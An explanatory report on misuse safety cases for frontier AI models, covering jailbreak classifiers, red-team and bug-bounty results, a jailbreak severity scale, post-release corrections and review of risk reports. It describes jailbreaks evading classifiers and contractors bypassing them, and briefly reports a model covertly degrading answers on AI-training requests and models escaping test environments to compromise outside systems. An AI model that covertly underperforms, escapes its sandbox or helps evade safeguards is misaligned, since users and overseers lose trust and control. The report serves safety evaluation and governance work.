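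Anthropic argued that Fable gives attackers no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers consistently send hacking tasks to Opus 4.8. Clymer and colleagues make a similar claim in their sketch, that a protected model is no riskier than a weaker, acceptable one. Anthropic's argument doesn't require an estimate of how many attacks there will be, but it holds only if Opus 4.8 was itself safe enough to release and the classifiers work against people who try to evade them.

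Anthropic tested the second condition in several ways. An automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable. In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with mitigations similar to Fable's. They found two jailbreaks that worked on a single task, but no universal one. Participants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

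The UK's AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its red team found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the team sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but it couldn't reliably get the model to complete a whole attack. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand top experts for several days, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Its case for release therefore depended heavily on noticing and fixing jailbreaks afterwards. Waiting for the institute's result would have allowed the evaluation to finish before release, but would have kept the model from ordinary users for longer. Three days after the release, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend access to both models until July.

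### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, divides the argument between two documents. A capabilities report covers whether a model has reached the High or Critical level, and a safeguards report covers whether the safeguards reduce the resulting risk enough. An internal advisory group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The split makes it easier to see whether a dispute is about the model's capabilities or its safeguards. But someone still has to check the safeguards against the level of capability found, because safeguards that suffice for one level may not suffice for the next.

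OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

In 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to move Astra from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed Critical rating in cybersecurity, and released the model two days later. The UK institute published its own test in December, three months after the release. With its safeguards off and no active defenders, Astra compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. This result supports OpenAI's rating but came too late to inform the release decision.

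### Whether preparation shortened the response

| | Claude Opus 4 | Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mainly biological weapons | Mainly cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Status when the developer acted | Threshold not ruled out | No threshold required the restriction | Not ruled out, then confirmed |
| Prepared in advance | Written plan, tested classifiers, running bug bounty | Classifier methods and request categories, but no published sketch | Framework with defined levels and two reports |
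| First release | General, May 2025 | Selected organisations, announced 7 April 2026 | General, 3 September 2026 |
| Time to general release | No separate wait | 15 weeks from first internal use, nine from the announcement | 27 days from the first public warning |

Preparation probably helped most with Opus 4. Anthropic had built and tested the ASL-3 protections before it knew whether it needed them, so it could switch them on at release. The work took months, and Opus 4 came out about seven months after the written plan and three months after the previous model, but for most of that time no finished model was waiting for the protections.

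Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave Anthropic time to work on its safeguards. In the nine weeks after the announcement, it tried out blocking classifiers on Opus 4.7, strengthened them and moved staff onto the work. Partners also used Mythos Preview to find software flaws, although Anthropic reported in June that checking, disclosing and repairing them had become the bottleneck. The delay reduces risk only to the extent that defenders complete those repairs.

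The two explanations overlap, because Anthropic built the new classifiers on its earlier biology work. Without that work, it might have needed to restrict access for much longer. The three timelines also start at different points. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and the leaked draft shows that Anthropic understood the danger by late March. OpenAI may also have suspected that Astra was dangerous well before it said so in public.

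The model Anthropic eventually released, Fable 5, was newer than the one it had held back, so part of the 15 weeks went into training it. Cyber mitigations may also be harder to build than biological ones, because far more legitimate users make requests that resemble an attacker's. Either difference could explain the longer wait, even if a sketch had no effect on it.

We cannot tell from these examples how long each response would have taken with more or less preparation. They come from only two companies, which chose what to disclose and whose staff, models and commercial pressures changed between releases. A fast release is not evidence of a good safety case, since a developer can release weeks sooner by accepting weaker evidence. To tell whether preparation or weaker evidence made a release faster, outsiders would need to know when the developer filled each gap in its argument and which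 gaps remained when it released the model.

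## Keeping the case valid after release

A mitigation-based safety case that is correct at release can be wrong a week later, even if the developer changes nothing. Only the developer's testers attack the mitigations before release, but anyone with an account can do so afterwards. Most of these users mean no harm, but Clymer and colleagues point out that they may find and share jailbreaks. A novice who could never have found a universal jailbreak can then copy one from a forum, so the evasion time the red team measured no longer applies.

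AISI notes that the steps of an attack that don't involve AI may also become easier, for example because equipment gets cheaper. The same answers from the model would then lead to more successful attacks.

### Three policies and a deadline

In the sketch, the developer deals with these changes by following three policies:

1. **Test before release.** The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below T.
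2. **Keep testing during deployment.** The red team can spend months on one line of attack, and it looks for jailbreaks wherever real attackers would.
3. **Correct a dangerous deployment within one month.** If the developer forecasts that risk will exceed T, it improves the mitigations. If that fails, it restricts access.

To coordinate these policies, the developer repeatedly forecasts how far risk would rise over the next month if the mitigations suddenly stopped working. If the forecast stays below T and any correction takes at most a month, the developer can finish the correction before risk passes T. If the forecast goes above T, the developer has to act at once, even though nothing has failed yet.

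Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. A real developer would replace it with the longest time it expects to need, and would also have to decide when that period starts. In the sketch's list of claims, the month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, but a footnote says it also covers the time needed to notice the risk. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year before the company found out, so a month counted from the discovery would have begun about 11 months too late. The safer rule is that noticing, deciding and correcting must together take less time than the risk takes to pass T.

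### Simulating a sudden universal jailbreak

To find out how long risk takes to pass T, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which the mitigations stop working. Novices start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak becomes available, and from then on the assistant helps everyone as much as the unprotected version would. They repeat the simulation many times and record how often attempts succeed before and after that day.

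In the published example, risk is steady before the jailbreak, then climbs and settles at a higher level. Risk takes three months to pass T, so a one-month correction is fast enough even if the developer takes up to two months to notice the jailbreak.

Risk rises slowly after a jailbreak because attackers still have work to do. Suppose an attack takes 12 weeks with the unprotected assistant and 36 weeks with the mitigations on, and every attacker gives up after 18 weeks. Nobody succeeds before the jailbreak. When it appears, an attacker nine weeks into an attempt has made as much progress as they would have made in three weeks with the unprotected assistant. They need nine more weeks, and finish just as they reach the 18-week limit. Attackers who are further along give up before they finish, and those who started later need more than nine weeks. The first success therefore comes nine weeks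 after the jailbreak, and a developer that fixes the problem within a month prevents any attack from succeeding.

The simulation depends on three assumptions:

- With the mitigations broken, the assistant behaves like the unprotected version. This is cautious, because a jailbreak often makes the answers worse.
- How fast an attacker's chance of success grows depends only on their current chance and on which assistant they can use. This is wrong for someone who has done everything except one step and needs a single answer. That person could succeed the same day.
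- The jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when. A jailbreak that makes the news could well attract more of them, and risk would then pass T sooner.

The printed pseudo-code also seems to count an attacker's earlier progress twice. If someone had a 1% chance of success just before the jailbreak, the code would give them a 2% chance just after it. This makes the estimated risk too high, so if the published example came from the same code, the real delay would be longer than three months.

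A developer cannot assume that the three-month figure applies to its own case, because the figure depends on how an attacker's chance of success grows over time. In the earlier worked example, every week of work adds the same chance of success. A universal jailbreak would therefore immediately raise the yearly rate of harm from 33.3 to 100 units, above the limit of 40, before any correction could take effect.

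The total for the year might still be acceptable. In that example, uplift is 13.3 units a year while the mitigations work and 80 units a year with a universal jailbreak. If the jailbreak works for one month of the year, the total is 18.9, just below the threshold of 20. If it works for two months, the total is 24.4. A developer therefore has to say whether T limits the rate of harm at every moment or the total over a year. If T limits the yearly total, the developer also has to put an upper limit on the number of jailbreaks it expects.

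### Attacks that take only days

Clymer and colleagues accept that responding within a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. The same is true if an attacker needs only a few answers, because they can collect them all before anyone notices. A faster response helps only a little, since even a developer that patches every jailbreak within 24 hours cannot retract answers it has already given or undo an attack completed before the patch.

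Many cyberattacks could be this fast. The network attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in tests would take an expert hours rather than weeks, and an attacker can run many copies of a model at once. Some attacks would take longer, such as those on well-defended targets, and a developer might still be able to use the response-time argument for these attacks. The industry has not settled on a way to handle cyber risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that all the forum's member companies name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting thresholds and developing mitigations for them can be challenging.

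For fast attacks, the developer has to replace the claim about response time with a claim about prevention. Suppose a universal cyber jailbreak would let attackers cause 50 units of damage before the developer could stop it, and the developer can accept 20 units a year. The developer then has to show that it expects no more than 0.4 such jailbreaks a year, or one every two and a half years. If responding twice as fast halved the damage, it could accept 0.8 a year. Either rate is hard to support with a few weeks of red teaming.

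The developer can also reduce the damage from each jailbreak by giving fewer people access to the most dangerous functions. Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, in the public Claude Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

Defenders can also repair software before attackers have a model that can find the flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. It proposes that they find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. Early repairs reduce the damage from a jailbreak however quickly the developer responds, but the people who maintain the software have to do most of the work.

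### Why Anthropic had to redeploy Claude Fable 5

A US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. With this method, they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The order's export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. It then trained a new classifier on the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only for approved US organisations.

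Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and gives little evidence of how well the classifier would block the next one. Tests outside the company provide some broader evidence. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published four weeks after the redeployment, reports that FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

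The Amazon finding probably did not make Anthropic's safety argument false. The company had argued that Fable gives attackers no more cyber help than the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. When it tested other models, many of them, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the researchers got past a classifier but got nothing that Opus 4.8 would not have given them. Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak that worked only on borderline requests.

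The government evidently judged the risk differently. A developer could make such a dispute less likely by publishing, before release, what its mitigations are supposed to stop. Anthropic published a detailed list only when it redeployed the model.

The list gives examples for each of Anthropic's four groups of cyber requests. The prohibited uses, which help attackers far more than defenders, include sabotaging power or water systems and attacking the infrastructure that directs internet traffic. The high-risk dual uses include penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's system to find its weaknesses. The classifiers should block penetration testing too, because they cannot check that the client agreed to it. They should allow benign work such as repairing known flaws and analysing existing malware.

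Finding new flaws is a borderline case. Anthropic wants to block only "high-uplift" searches, for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, so what counts as high-uplift changes whenever another company releases a better model. The cyber classifiers also do not cover fraud without malware, cryptocurrency wallet theft or cheating in games. Separate classifiers cover some of these, but a developer claiming to limit all computer crime would need further evidence.

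### Ranking a newly found jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

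- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** On how many kinds of target or task does it work? A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
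- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker get hold of it? A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, scores zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Assessors may raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix will be available soon, or because attackers could combine the jailbreak with another open weakness.

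Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have had a high rating, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and an attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also have a capability gain at or near zero, because weaker models could do the same work. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of the dispute that led to the scale's creation. Comparing against existing tools is a reasonable way to measure what one jailbreak adds. But it also means that a rival's poorly protected model can lower the rating of every similar jailbreak elsewhere, even though the total danger has increased.

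A rating helps the developer decide what to fix first. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. But a developer can't tell from a rating whether risk is still below T. To find out, it has to put the shorter evasion time into its risk model. It should also rate a secret jailbreak again if somebody publishes it.

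The Frontier Model Forum's common scale, which Ferreira reported, followed four months later. A shared scale would help outsiders who report jailbreaks, because at present the developer largely decides how seriously to take their reports. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen, but they dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for updates and do not guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A company without one can make only a weak claim to follow the second policy, since people who find its weaknesses may have nobody to tell.

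### Other corrections after release

Developers also change mitigations because customers object. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to some requests about training frontier AI models, without telling the user. After a backlash, Anthropic announced within days that it would openly pass these requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Openness is fairer to legitimate users, who can see why an answer is poor, but it also lets attackers see at once that an attempt has failed. A developer that made the same change to its weapons safeguards would therefore have to measure evasion times again.

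Anthropic's biology classifiers were so strict at first that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic later narrowed them, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that they now trigger on far fewer harmless requests. This helps researchers, but any loosened classifier might also let through something it used to catch. The developer should first try all its recorded jailbreaks on the new version, then give the red team time to look for new ones that work only on that version.

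OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026 after its models escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, and no malicious user was involved. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the growing cyber capabilities of frontier systems. An accident like this can still bear on a misuse case, because it may show that the models are better at attacking real systems than the capability tests suggested.

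### When to reopen the case

A developer should decide before release which events will make it reopen the safety case. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template for company policies, calls for reassessing the policy at least once a year or whenever there is a material change. A change is material to a safety case if it could make one of the case's claims false.

| Event | Claim that may now be false | What to check first |
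|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a new jailbreak | Evasion takes long enough | How many test requests it unlocks, and whether small edits get around the patch |
| The developer puts a stronger model behind the same mitigations | The unprotected model adds no more risk than estimated | New capability tests, and the higher pass mark they may imply |
| The developer adds a product setting, such as a new tool or platform | The mitigations run everywhere and work as they did in the test | A trigger phrase on every route, then red teaming with the new setting on |
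| The threat changes | The attacker, pathway and test requests are still the right ones | Recent misuse reports, and a new list of requests from threat experts |
| The developer loosens or replaces a mitigation | The tested mitigations are no harder to beat than the deployed ones | Recorded jailbreaks, then new red teaming |

The new jailbreak may have appeared at another company. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes member companies' procedures for sharing jailbreaks and other ways around their safeguards. A developer that receives such a report should try the technique on its own model the same day, because attackers may do the same.

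If each claim in the argument has its own evidence, the developer can respond to some events by replacing only the evidence for the affected claim and recalculating the risk. A stronger model usually affects the most claims, because it can change the pathway, the attacker and the amount of harm.

Drills test whether the developer can meet its own deadline. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release. An outside tester could secretly use a working jailbreak on the live service while an observer records how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do and fix it. The observer should record each time separately, because training a classifier faster does not help if the report sits unread for two weeks. The drill should also include restricting access, which is the last resort in the third policy.

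In its June suspension, Anthropic cut off access almost immediately but needed up to 18 days to build a correction that the government would accept. It also had no way to exclude only some of its users. A developer that has verified its users in advance can restrict the riskiest group and keep the model available to everyone else, which should make it less reluctant to act early.

Between drills, the developer can update the safety case with live data. Researchers sometimes call this a dynamic safety case. In the approach AISI describes, a continuous evaluation or a jailbreak bounty provides an ongoing signal of risk. For example, the developer could recalculate evasion time every night from the bounty's latest results. If the pass mark is six hours per answer and the estimate falls from nine hours to seven, staff have a warning while the claim is still true. The developer can also track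 how many platforms pass the trigger-phrase check and how quickly banned users return.

OpenAI is working towards a similar practice for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The paper covers misalignment rather than misuse, and treats full safety cases as a long-term aim.

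Live data can also be falsely reassuring. If the bounty receives no reports for a month, the mitigations may be holding, or people may be selling their jailbreaks elsewhere. The developer can better tell which is happening if it also pays a fixed team to keep attacking and records the team's hours. Automatic updates won't reveal a pathway that nobody thought to measure, so threat experts still have to reread the whole argument regularly, even when all the metrics look good.

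## Judging whether the case holds

The person who must accept or reject the finished safety case usually did not write it, cannot repeat the red team's work, and may have only a few days to decide before a planned release.

The UK's AI Security Institute has proposed a review loop with three roles. A writer sets out the argument and its evidence. A red team then attacks the argument rather than the model, looking for ways the top-level claim could be false even if every test result is correct. The writer answers the objections or revises the case, and the two repeat the exchange. Finally, a decision-maker judges whether the system is safe enough. The decision-maker should read the remaining objections in the red team's own words, because a writer who summarises them has an incentive to play them down.

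METR (2026) took the red team's role for the chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argues that there is very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review. METR also drew on its previous review, of a report on sabotage risk from the same model. For that review, it had seen five passages missing from the public version of the report, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. But it published the review in May, about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so the review could influence the next report but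 not the release.

### Six checks, in order

A reviewer with little time should start with the checks that need only the document. If the case fails one, the writer has to revise it before the slower checks are worth doing.

1. Read the top-level claim. It should name an outcome, a limit and a comparison, such as a world without the model. If two people who knew all the facts could still disagree about whether the claim is true, it is too vague.
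2. Compare the scope with the decision. The case should list the models, products, users, attackers and dates it covers. If the release includes something that is not on the list, the developer has not argued that it is safe.
3. Find out who did the testing, who paid them, and whether they could publish a bad result.
4. Compare the tested system with the one that users will get, including every route to the model.
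5. Find the uncertain number that could most easily reverse the conclusion, and ask what supports it.
6. Ask who can halt the release, and whether they will see the objections before they decide.

For the fourth check, the reviewer needs to know exactly how the developer ran each test. Companies often leave these details out. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. The standard was written for capability benchmarks, but a reviewer could ask the same questions about a safeguard evaluation.

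The fifth check is easiest if the reviewer works backwards from the threshold. In the earlier worked example, attackers made ten attempts a year, evasion took twice as long as the work, and the uplift was 13.3 against a threshold of 20. The uplift would reach 20 if there were 15 attempts, or if evasion took only 1.5 times as long as the work. The reviewer can ask the experts whether they could rule out 15 attempts. If they could not, the developer needs better evidence about attackers or stronger mitigations rather than a more precise risk model.

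### How much confidence the argument needs

A case can pass all six checks and still be wrong, so the decision-maker also needs to know how likely that is. Developers mostly express their confidence in words. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across many situations. It supports this with four claims, each of which supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Such a conclusion can be stronger than any one of the claims because separate pieces of evidence can reinforce each other. The claims in a misuse case mostly form a chain, in which one false claim can defeat the conclusion, so each added claim should lower a reader's confidence in the whole case.

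Suppose a case depends on seven claims, as the model sketch in an earlier section does, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95^7, or about 70%. That chance falls to 65% if no two claims can be false together, and rises to 95% if all seven are always true or false together. A developer who is 95% confident in each claim may therefore have much less reason to be confident in the conclusion.

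Because T is a limit on expected harm, the decision-maker can calculate how much confidence is enough. Let c be the chance that the argument is right, U_right the uplift if it is, and U_wrong the uplift if it is not. The expected uplift stays at or below T if

c ≥ (U_wrong − T) / (U_wrong − U_right)

In the worked example, uplift is 13.3 with working mitigations and 80 with none, and T is 20. The developer needs to be at least 90% confident in the case, since 60 divided by 66.7 is 0.9. If the case depends on seven independent claims, each would need to be about 98.5% likely to be true. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because a single false claim will rarely disable every mitigation. A developer could lower the required confidence by adding a mitigation that still works if the main argument fails, which reduces U_wrong.

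Probably nobody can tell a claim that is 98.5% likely to be true from one that is 95% likely. Too few past AI safety cases exist to check such judgements against, and the people who estimate the probabilities often wrote the claims themselves. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found it difficult to arrive at numbers, but the attempt could still improve the case.

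Another method is to list the defeaters for each claim and record how the developer dealt with them. Reviewers can check the list without agreeing on a probability. However, a long list of resolved doubts can look impressive even if the most serious doubt is missing, and neither method assigns any probability to a pathway that nobody has thought of. The calculation is therefore most useful for rejecting a case. If the developer's estimates imply 70% confidence and the release needs 90%, the decision-maker can reject the case without deciding whether those estimates are too generous.

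### Checking Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July. Its chapters on chemical and biological weapons serve a similar purpose to a safety case, though Anthropic does not call them one, because they have to explain why it is acceptable to offer models that might help someone build such a weapon.

**The claim.** Anthropic concludes that the risk is low but not negligible. It sets no numerical limit, so a reader cannot say what finding would make the conclusion false. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* also notes that the argument on weapons is less formalised than the one on misalignment, so the reviewer has to piece together the supporting claims. From the account by thezvi, there are at least four:

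- The classifiers make it hard for people with basic training to get sustained help with known types of weapon.
- Well-resourced groups gain little from AI when they make known weapons, because they could make them anyway.
- The models cannot yet replace the scarce experts that a group would need to develop a novel weapon.
- A single conversation is unlikely to help much, because the models have poor strategic judgement.

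thezvi disputes the second claim on the grounds that making a weapon much easier to build matters even if the group could have managed without help. That seems right, since a group that can finish in one year instead of five may be more willing to start. On the fourth claim, thezvi objects that an attacker may lack a particular piece of knowledge and not a strategy.

Anthropic considers well-resourced groups in its chapter on novel weapons, but its security for model weights is still at the ASL-3 level, which does not cover attacks by nation states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends stronger protection for models that could significantly help expert teams make novel weapons, so that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic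 does not commit to meeting it alone.

Whether the recommendation applies depends on the threshold, and Anthropic reworded the threshold before judging that its models were below it. thezvi accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that route. thezvi also expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should need much stronger reasons to do so when a release is pending. A reviewer can apply both the old and new wordings. If the model is below the threshold only under the new wording, the developer has to justify the change in its safety case.

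Outsiders did some of the most useful testing. In thezvi's reading, the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. This gap means that Anthropic's own testing understates what a capable attacker could find. The institute's evidence is also more credible because it does not depend on Anthropic for income.

Anthropic has since built its automated red team, which did at least as well as the bug bounties the company ran on its biological classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. But if the institute also outperforms the bounties, matching them would not show that the automated red team is as good as the best outsiders.

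**The tested and deployed settings.** The report contains strong evidence against the assumption that the classifiers cover every route to the models. Besides the long gap on the contractor platforms, Anthropic disclosed that a small number of contractors had found a way to get a key to Mythos Preview that let them have unrestricted conversations with it. The company reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. In both incidents people went around the classifiers, so tests of the classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks are not relevant to either. A reviewer should ask for a complete list of routes and a recent check of each one before accepting any claim about the mitigations.

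**The most uncertain number.** For novel weapons, Anthropic multiplies three rough probabilities. Assuming about ten groups might try, this gives the published range for the risk per decade, from one in 20,000 to one in 50.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given group tries to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone releases the weapon within a decade, on purpose or by accident | 5% | 20% |
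| All three steps, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three steps, for ten groups | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

thezvi asks how many groups there are, since that number matters as much as the other inputs. With 20 groups, the high estimate would be one in 25. thezvi also thinks the probabilities of an attempt and of a release are too low, given the history of state weapons programmes and laboratory accidents.

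These figures describe the total danger, not the part that Anthropic's models add. To find that part, the company would need to estimate each group's chance of success with and without the models. If the models raised it from 5% to 10%, for example, they would account for half of the high estimate, or one in 100 per decade. Anthropic expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, and notes that even a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A one-in-100 risk per decade of something ten times worse comes to about the same amount each year. That risk is hard to call low, although the low estimate would be hundreds of times smaller.

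Under version 3.0 of the policy, the company's experts draft a Risk Report and separate internal reviewers criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, receive the report afterwards. They need to approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

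The same version requires a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. For now, Anthropic applies that label to a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. A model could therefore be very dangerous in biology without triggering the required review, if its AI research ability fell below that threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had replaced version 3.0 by the time of the August report, which lists changes to governance, review and redaction since February. The trust can now ask for an outside review, but according to thezvi, it did not ask for one for this report.

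Version 3.0 of the policy allows Anthropic to redact material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, and to keep dangerous information from attackers. Public safety is a good reason to withhold the details of a weapons pathway, but readers of the public version cannot tell whether a redaction hides dangerous details or a weak argument. An outside reviewer could, because reviewers receive a copy with only the legally necessary redactions. They are also asked to say publicly whether the other redactions are reasonable.

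The same problem came up in a dispute about incidents in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic said its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to the company that nobody outside Anthropic can evaluate this claim while it withholds the logs. Those incidents involved no malicious user, but a developer's claim about its misuse classifiers would be just as hard to check.

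On the public evidence, a reviewer could accept "low" as an honest judgement, and thezvi finds it reasonable for now. But the chapters could not be accepted as a completed safety case until Anthropic stated a limit, accounted for every route to its models, and estimated what the models add. Anthropic should also compare its assumptions about attackers with the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out a month later.

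Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing most of the facts that count against it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly finds that the Risk Reports in the company's new system improve transparency but depend largely on self-reporting.

### Whether AI safety cases start too late

Some specialists in safety assurance think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 paper by three researchers based in York, argues that AI safety cases pay too little attention to hazard analysis and to the whole life of a system.

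In established practice, engineers begin by listing hazards, or potential sources of harm. They try to eliminate each hazard, and where they cannot, they make the harm less likely or less severe. They record this in a hazard log, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. This work starts before the system is built and continues until it is taken out of service. Many AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that tests have found no unacceptable danger. The researchers contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they did not crash in tests.

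They warn that a document written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. For chemical and biological weapons, they would start with the training data, since that is where a model gets its dangerous knowledge. Developers cannot remove all the dangerous material, so they would add safety training and then further guardrails for the requests that still get through. The risk owner would also have to accept side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more because of its training.

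The criticism is partly fair when applied to misuse cases. The 2025 sketch by Clymer and colleagues covers the period after release thoroughly, with continuous red teaming and a deadline for corrections. It gives much less attention to decisions before or during training, such as whether to filter the data. Those decisions matter most for open-weight models, because few other mitigations still work after release.

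The York researchers also describe a British legal principle that would change how developers use T. It requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and lets them stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the worked example, a developer with an uplift of 13.3 has met its threshold of 20 and could stop there, but the British principle would still require it to adopt a cheap classifier that cut the uplift to eight, or explain why the classifier was not worth the cost. A reviewer of any case based on a threshold can also ask what the next mitigation on the list was and why the developer did not use it.

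### Whether they become stamps of approval

In November 2026, Westover made a more hostile criticism in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. It concerns proposals that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and to halt development if it could not. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to let progress continue. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

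Westover has other objections. Without clear criteria, auditors could favour one company over another. Blocking only dangerous releases would not stop thieves from stealing a model, or the recipe for one, before its release. Companies might avoid testing their models on risky tasks, because a bad result could stop a release. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer simpler rules, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

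Commercial pressure is a serious problem for any review, and a written argument does not remove it. METR showed some independence in its review of the February report by telling Anthropic that the company had not supported its conclusion. But METR could not delay the model, and Anthropic chose which material to share.

The best argument for safety cases is that they make weak reasoning easier to find. thezvi could challenge the claim about poor strategic judgement only because Anthropic had written it down, and anyone can multiply the company's three probabilities and ask about the number of groups, which is missing. This argument holds only if critics can see the case and someone has to answer them. If the developer keeps the case secret, chooses a friendly reviewer and decides afterwards what counts as passing, Westover's prediction is probably right.

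The York paper also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A developer can reduce this danger by having the red team write its own case that the model is unsafe. The York researchers dislike a related idea, the risk case, and point out that the UK Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected it. Still, a decision-maker who reads only the argument for release is likely to underestimate what could go wrong.

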